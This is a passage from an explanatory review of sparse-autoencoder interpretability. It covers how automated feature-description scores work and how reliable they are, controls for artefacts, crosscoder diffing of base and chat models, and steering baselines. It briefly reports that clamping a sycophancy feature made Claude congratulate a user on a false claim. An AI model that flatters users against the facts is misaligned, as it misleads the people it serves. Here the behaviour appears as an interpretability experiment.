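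Detection and fuzzing cost less than simulation because they ask the scorer easier questions. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and says which ones the description fits. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) of EleutherAI developed the pipeline further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They added *surprisal*, which measures whether the description helps a language model predict the active passages, and *embedding*, in which a small model measures how similar the description and a passage are in meaning. With Llama 3.1 70B as scorer and 100 passages per feature, detection for 100,000 features cost about $590 and simulation between $3,600 and $18,700, while embedding, with its smaller model, cost about $50.

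As a check on the tests, people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the text were compared with the test scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only about 0.3 for the two cheapest tests.

Paulo and colleagues also compared explainers. The table gives median scores, and for fuzzing and detection a scorer that guesses gets about 0.5.

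| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Nobody (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

In EleutherAI's earlier post, open models did somewhat worse than Claude. Here the larger Llama matched Claude, although Paulo and colleagues noted that they hadn't tuned their prompts for Claude. Human descriptions did better only on simulation, and they covered just 100 features. Since a person and two quite different models all scored around 0.75, a better explainer alone probably won't raise the scores much.

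The same tests support the core claim of Anthropic's 2023 article, that features are easier to describe than neurons, in much larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median fuzzing score was 0.81 for features and 0.55 for neurons, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. However, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

### Too broad and too narrow

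EleutherAI's post describes a hypothetical feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose the detection test has ten passages where the feature is active (six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop") and ten where it is inactive. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

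| Description | Active passages accepted | Score if no inactive passage contains "stop" | Score if five inactive passages contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 10 of 10 | 100% | 75% |
| Too narrow | 6 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

With randomly chosen inactive passages, the broad description gets a perfect score because hardly any of them contain "stop". It loses marks only when the test includes phrases like "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, since most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, and suggest taking harder passages from features with similar directions.

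The score also depends on which active passages the test includes. If the test used only the feature's strongest examples, and those all said "don't stop", the narrow description would score 100% too.

Descriptions of features can be too narrow or too vague. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an explainer that saw only the examples that activated it most strongly described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. An explainer that saw examples of all strengths also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow description scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the full range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. On average, using the full range worked slightly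 better.

Another test is to write new text that fits a feature's description and check whether the feature activates. EleutherAI tried this and found that for a significant fraction of descriptions, none of the text activated the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with description scores above 0.9 that were active on none of the passages written to activate them. For three of the eight, the cause may be how the passages began. The paper also shows features that scored 0.6 or lower but tended to make sense to a person reading their examples.

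Some of the problems come from describing features in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions, and asked whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. They suggested using something more like a programming language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) built such a notation in *Semantic Regexes*, and its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) kept ordinary language in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, but had an AI agent propose rival descriptions and test them on targeted prompts. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in one attempt.

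### What a feature does to the output

Even a perfect description of when a feature is active doesn't explain what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest, by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers picked groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned a concept such as numbers, verbs or places, and swapped their values in tasks that depend on that concept. In most tasks, this had about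 as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by measuring which tokens activated them. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

That result was for neurons and may not hold for features from a sparse autoencoder. EleutherAI's work suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its ordinary description scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues added *intervention scoring*, which strengthens a feature while the model writes, then measures whether the altered text raises the probability that another language model assigns to a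 description of the effect. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones, so a feature with a low fuzzing score may still have a role that can be described.

*From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes what activates a feature separately from what the feature does to the model's output. The second description is the one that matters for steering a model. On 100 features, the agent's descriptions of effects on the output scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. Language models made some of the judgments behind these scores.

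### How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers also use these scores to decide which kind of autoencoder is best, so small differences between scores can influence which method people adopt. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the SAEBench version of the score is the share of passages on which a language model correctly predicts whether a feature is active.

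Changing the scorer seems to make fairly little difference. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new training method, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated with those of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81 to 0.94.

The choice of passages strongly affects the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description for autoencoders on Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, on every test and for both models. For detection on Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50% of the variation in scores and the autoencoder's design for 11%.

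The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. When the researchers drew new passages from the same collection, lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore be picking mostly features that scored well by chance.

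Some of this instability may come from small samples. Van der Ben and colleagues used 320,000 tokens from each text collection, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million, so many features had few active passages to choose from. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing matched human ratings best, but van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change they tried, even just rewording the description. Detection scores barely moved when the wording changed. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that authors name their text collection and explainer, report how many times they drew passages, and include at least one measure of stability.

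Test items can reveal the correct answer without the description. Chen examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 8. The site had cut most active examples into 17-token passages with the strongest activity on the ninth token, so that token was nearly always marked in active examples and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that ignored the description and accepted any passage with a marked ninth token had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

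Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Still, a rule that ignores the descriptions can score higher than 0.838, so that score is weaker evidence for them than it seems.

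Chen then cut new passages at random points, which removed the position clue, and had a commercial model called Jev run the simulation test on 49 features. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore carry information about when features are active, but Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on the original Neuronpedia passages.

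## Checking whether the method produced the finding

A feature can have an accurate description and still be a product of the autoencoder. Text is full of regular patterns, so a program that looks for rarely active directions in anything computed from text will probably find some that people recognise. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, but said their results suggested features "have some existence beyond individual models".

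Bricken and colleagues' evidence was that features recurred in two transformers with different random starting points. The Arabic feature appeared in both, and they also looked for the closest counterpart of every feature in one transformer's dictionary among the features in the other's. The median correlation between a feature's activity and its counterpart's was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They called this the most minimal version of recurrence one could hope for, since the two models had the same design and training data. They also conceded that the features might come from the method used to train the dictionaries and recur because that method is consistent. The uninterpretable direction that appeared in both of Nanda's autoencoders may be an example.

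Separating the two explanations means changing one part of the set-up at a time:

| Control | What to run | What to compare | Sign that the tool shaped the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | The same autoencoder from a different random start | How many features have a close counterpart | Many features have none |
| Another dictionary size | Autoencoders of several sizes on the same activations | Which features are new, split or merged | The list of features changes with every size |
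| Untrained network | The same autoencoder on a model with random weights | Every score reported for the real model | The random model scores about as well |
| Another training objective | The same model and data with a different sparsity rule | Whether the finding appears under both rules | It appears under only one |

### Matching features between dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 3,000 in another, or to nothing. Researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions. In a space with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The closest of 32,000 random directions to a given feature usually has a similarity of only about 0.15, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

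Suppose two small dictionaries, A and B, have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Matching each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. Two of the three features pass a threshold of 0.7, so the dictionaries appear to share 67% of their features. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to pair up two lists, gives each feature a different partner and maximises the total similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.60. Only the first pair passes the threshold, so the share falls to 33%.

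In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI used the Hungarian algorithm and found that the two methods gave almost the same share. They also counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Two features can also activate on the same text but appear to have different effects. Bricken and colleagues found a pair, one from each transformer, whose activity correlated at 0.98 but whose effects on the model's next-token scores were negatively correlated. Both features were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly raised the probability of the full stop that follows it. Their effects on other tokens were small and looked like noise, but they made the overall correlation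 negative. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, similarity in activity and similarity in effects agreed much better.

### A new random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The two shared 42% of their features. Among nine such autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each and different starting weights, shared 30% of their features.

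Many of the unshared features made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description of characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more dictionaries scored better on average, but a feature could score well without recurring. Not finding a feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

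Sharing a random seed can also make unrelated dictionaries look alike. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every autoencoder in Gemma Scope from the same seed. Another group had used those autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed. Repeating a Gemma Scope comparison on dictionaries from different seeds, such as those in the second Gemma Scope, would help show whether the seed produced the similarity.

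The figures of 30% and 42% depend on how the sparse autoencoders are configured and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds rose with longer training and fell with a larger dictionary or more features active at once. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty, which penalizes the total strength of the features, agreed more than top-k autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported overlaps above 90%, but with smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had also described its training runs as robust across two seeds. Bricken and colleagues used a fairly small dictionary and an L1 penalty too, so their stronger result doesn't contradict the later one.

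Part of the disagreement between seeds may also be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. It covered several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Each unstable feature had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

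Gerasimov and colleagues also used artificial data to show how an autoencoder can find the right region of the activation space but divide it up differently each time. For example, three arrows drawn 120 degrees apart on a sheet of paper can be added in different amounts to reach any point on the sheet, and so can the same arrows turned by 60 degrees. But each turned arrow has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the first set. A replicator who counts features as shared only above a similarity of 0.7 would report none, although both sets describe the same sheet.

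Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This qualifies the 2023 claim that features exist beyond individual models. Many features recur across training runs, especially those that matter most to the model's predictions, but the full list depends on the run. A replicator basing an argument on one feature should first check that it reappears when the dictionary is trained with a new seed.

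### Another dictionary size

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that one feature can become several as the dictionary grows. With 512 features, their autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, one active on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded readable text. The researchers called this *feature splitting*, and conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features. A smaller dictionary would then summarise that set, so the choice of size would affect detail but not accuracy.

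In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of units. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

*Stitching* adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing that information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the information and now counts it twice, so the researchers replace the matching features with the new one instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used similarity as a shortcut. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary usually improved it. For Gemma Scope they set the threshold at 0.4, so 0.7 is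 not a universal standard.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and that dictionary reconstructed activations noticeably worse wherever the phrase occurred. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features that larger ones find, which is still compatible with the 2023 conjecture.

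Features also merge, which is a bigger problem for the conjecture. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for every combination and activate only "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. One feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$ to produce the same reconstruction, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The larger dictionary gets a lower loss without describing anything new, and its features are less fundamental than those of the smaller one.

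To see whether this happens in a language model, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on the model's activations. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts about science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the description of the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions.

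Within the range they tested, Leask and colleagues found no support for the conjecture that larger dictionaries converge on an ideal set. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they were unsure whether an ideal set exists. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A claim such as "the model has three features for base64" is a claim about the dictionary. The claim that the model treats base64 digits differently from base64 letters is easier to defend, because a researcher can test it without relying on a single dictionary.

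### An untrained network

Autoencoders learn from activations, which reflect both the model and the text that passes through it. Bricken and colleagues tried to separate these influences by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't interpret others, which seemed to respond to arbitrary collections of contexts. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

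They reached that conclusion by reading features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the automated scores that most researchers now rely on would show the same difference. They trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each:

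- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, drawn so that each matrix kept its original average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, left intact.

They also ran a harsher control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so nothing linked two occurrences of the same token.

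Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the 2023 result on a one-layer model.

A random network can produce describable features because its input is still language. Each word enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers always transform that list in the same way. A rare word can therefore still produce a rare and consistent pattern in later layers. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that random layers can preserve such structure and perhaps sharpen it, but they did not establish which effect explains their main result.

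The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with *entropy*, which is 0 if a feature activates on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if features in later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in the randomised models, where features mostly tracked one word or a few. A feature for the word "file", for example, is easy to describe and score whether or not the network has learned anything.

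Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average description score can't establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find anything learned in real models. Anyone claiming that features reveal what a model has learned should report the same score for a random version of the model, along with a measure such as entropy that can distinguish the two. Loss recovered doesn't help with this comparison, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is almost nothing to recover.

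### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The data had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. This ratio of directions to dimensions is far higher than in Conjecture's artificial data and closer to that of today's dictionaries. The researchers gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0.

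When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a third recent design recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Top-k, which SAELens labels as legacy, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, top-k found 99.9% and BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, however, top-k features were less likely to recur across seeds, so the designs that give the most consistent features may not be the ones that recover the most true directions. Unlike real features, the artificial directions also occurred independently of one another.

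The team trained three restricted autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values, so it could learn only when to use each one. The second had an encoder fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the third, training could move the decoder directions, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

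This third version came close to the fully trained autoencoder on everything the team measured. It scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts the model has learned, such as which country Paris is in. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

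The version that did so well is not very random, though. Training can turn a direction by 37 degrees while its similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8, and 36% of its squared length then comes from training. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. For one design, the fully trained version explained 0.85 of the variation, the version that could move a little explained 0.79, and either frozen version explained about 0.6. On editing facts, the version with fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74 after full training. However, the version with fixed directions matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting on a test of whether a single feature can detect a concept. The team's explanation is that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any concept by chance.

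The baselines are most useful for choosing an evaluation measure. At least in these experiments, reconstruction and fact editing can distinguish a trained dictionary from a frozen one, but single-feature detection barely can. The team described its work as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### One dictionary for two models

In October 2024 Anthropic published a way to find out what chat training adds to a base model. It used a crosscoder, a dictionary that reads activations from several places at once, here the same layer of the base and chat versions. For each token, the crosscoder produces one set of feature strengths $f_j$, but each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

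$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

The directions don't have a fixed length. The sparsity penalty multiplies each strength by the combined length of the two directions:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

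If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model, the penalty shrinks its base direction to nothing. Anthropic therefore compared the two lengths to sort the features:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction has length zero. On a chart of all the features, the values fell into three separate groups, which looked like base-only, shared and chat-only features. The chat-only group was the most interesting because it seemed to contain the concepts that chat training had introduced.

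Outsiders reproduced this on Gemma 2 2B. Connor Kissane, Nanda and colleagues published a replication the same month, with code and a trained crosscoder. Clément Dumas worked on another during a training programme under Nanda. His project page, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), reports that the features specific to the chat model were highly interpretable and includes a notebook for examining them. At that point, the lab's claim looked confirmed.

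### Why shared features looked new

A feature that exists only in the chat model should have a base direction of length zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether a length of zero proves that the feature is absent from the base model. They found two ways the sparsity penalty can produce a length of zero even when the base model has the feature.

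They called one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose both models represent the same concept along the same direction, with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. Fix the shared strength $f$ at 1 and let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the chat and base directions. Training minimises

$$(2-a)^2+(0.5-b)^2+\lambda(a+b)$$

The best lengths are $a=2-\lambda/2$ and $b=0.5-\lambda/2$, and neither can be negative. When $\lambda$ is 1, $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the feature is classified as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The true lengths would have given a $\Delta$ of 0.875, outside the chat-only range. The same shrinkage occurs in ordinary autoencoders, but here it makes a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction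 error for that model.

The other failure is *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for an autoencoder's feature). Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature that has two directions of length 1, for a sparsity penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. It can also use two features that are active on the same tokens, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction. Each adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the total is again $2\lambda$, and the reconstruction is equally good. The training objective therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, which is the correct description. If training produces the pair instead, a researcher who looks at the chat-only group will find a concept that seems new, even though the base-only group has a matching feature.

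Minder and colleagues found such twins, pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1. To test the remaining chat-only features, they developed *latent scaling*, which finds the multiple of a feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. The ratio of the first multiple to the second is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the contribution has length 1.5, so the best multiples are 0.5/1.5 for the base model and 2/1.5 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.25, which shows that the base model has the feature too, although the crosscoder gave it a value of zero there.

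The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, because decoupling shows up in the reconstruction and shrinkage in the error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in their own L1 crosscoder failed at least one of these tests. They found similar effects in the crosscoders that Kissane's team had trained independently, so the first replications, by copying the method faithfully, had also reproduced its artefact.

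### A different sparsity rule

To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction and so doesn't push a small but useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages twins because it limits the number of active features, and a pair of twins uses two places where a shared feature uses one. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma 2 2B models, with an L0 of about 100 for each.

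The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled far fewer features as chat-only, but most of these passed the tests. When the researchers took equal numbers of the highest-ranking features from each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more genuine ones at every threshold they tried. They found the same contrast in two Llama 3 chat models and in models that other groups had trained further for reasoning and medicine.

Latent scaling is the researchers' own measure, so they also ran a test that didn't depend on it. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They judged the features by how close the output came to the chat model's own predictions. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap to those predictions over the start of a response, and adding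 the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta$ did no better than the other half, or did worse. When the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the higher-ranked half did better, so the L1 crosscoder had found real chat features but mislabelled many others.

The surviving features are easy to connect with how a chatbot behaves. One is active when the user asks about the model's own experiences ("When were you scared?") and much less active on "When are people scared?". Another is active when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features are mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed the gap about as much as the better half of the chat-only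 features did.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also reported a problem with their method in their preliminary work, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Features exclusive to one model tended to be more polysemantic and more often active, which made them hard to interpret. This fits the result on Gemma, where the chat-only features most affected by the two artefacts were also the hardest to describe.

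A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models, can reveal what chat training changed, but the length comparison is reliable only under a suitable sparsity rule. Even with the improved crosscoder, the reconstruction error over full responses accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did. The crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created a feature or made an old one active in new situations. Minder and colleagues studied mostly small models and middle layers, so someone applying the method to a larger model would need to run latent scaling again before trusting the chat-only label.

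## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

A dictionary can pass every control for artefacts and still perform worse on a task than a method that needs no dictionary. This became a practical concern in May 2024, when Anthropic moved from applying sparse autoencoders to toy-sized models to applying them to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, leaving nearly 12 million live ones.

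One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers then *clamped* features, meaning they held them at a chosen value while the model wrote. With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, a behaviour now famous as "Golden Gate Claude". With a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum, Claude congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without clamping, it told the same user that the saying was old.

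Templeton and colleagues claimed that the features were interpretable and that steering with them was "remarkably effective". They were more careful about usefulness. They called features concerning deception, bias or unsafe code plausibly useful for safety, but said they had not shown that any of these features were useful.

The article had a baseline for the first claim. Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features did clearly better. The steering demonstrations compared the steered answer only with Claude's ordinary answer. That shows that the feature affects the output, but not whether a one-line instruction to pretend to be a bridge, which is what most people would use, would have worked as well. Claude 3 Sonnet's activations were private, so outsiders compared steering with instructions on open-weight models instead.

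### What makes a comparison fair

A *baseline* is a simple method that a new one has to beat. Sparse autoencoders have three obvious baselines: a prompt, a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and the *difference of averages*, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

The third needs no training and is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose two texts about bridges give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two other texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and the difference is (3, −1). Taking the dot product of each text's activations with this difference gives 8 and 14 for the bridge texts and 2 and 0 for the others, so the difference can be used to detect bridges. Adding a positive multiple of it to the model's activations steers the model towards bridges.

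Competing methods should be tested on the same task with the same examples, and the baseline should be tuned as carefully as the method the researcher favours. Tuning should also use different examples from the final test. Suppose ten versions of a classifier are each right 80% of the time. On a test of 100 examples, their scores will typically vary by about 4 points either way, and if their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. In this example, a researcher who compares ten sparse autoencoders with one probe and reports the best autoencoder's test score would overstate its accuracy by about six points on average.

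Testing one concept is also not enough to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, because the result can change with the concept. In an early progress update from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda took a steering vector for anger that other researchers had made by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger". Adding only the single anger feature from their sparse autoencoder produced more angry text than the steering vector did, for the same damage to the model's predictions. But when they replaced a steering vector for weddings with a combination of hand-picked, interpretable wedding features, the replacement did notably worse than the original.

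### AxBench, step by step

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford ran this kind of test on 500 concepts at a time. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's open dictionaries, so every concept had at least a nominally matching feature. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that worked the concept into replies to ordinary requests, and the Gemma model wrote 72 answers without it. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so all 144 cost less than a cent. The supervised methods learned from these examples. The sparse autoencoder was already trained, and Wu and colleagues used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. They also ran a variant, here called "feature chosen by test", that searched the autoencoder's features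 for the one that best separated the two sets of answers.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. It measures detection by *AUC*, the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so random guessing gets 0.5. For steering, each method changed the model's activations at 14 strengths while the model answered ten everyday requests. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brought in the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was. Five of the requests were used to choose the best strength for each concept and method, and the other five gave the reported score.

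The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 gets

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{2}} = 1.5$$

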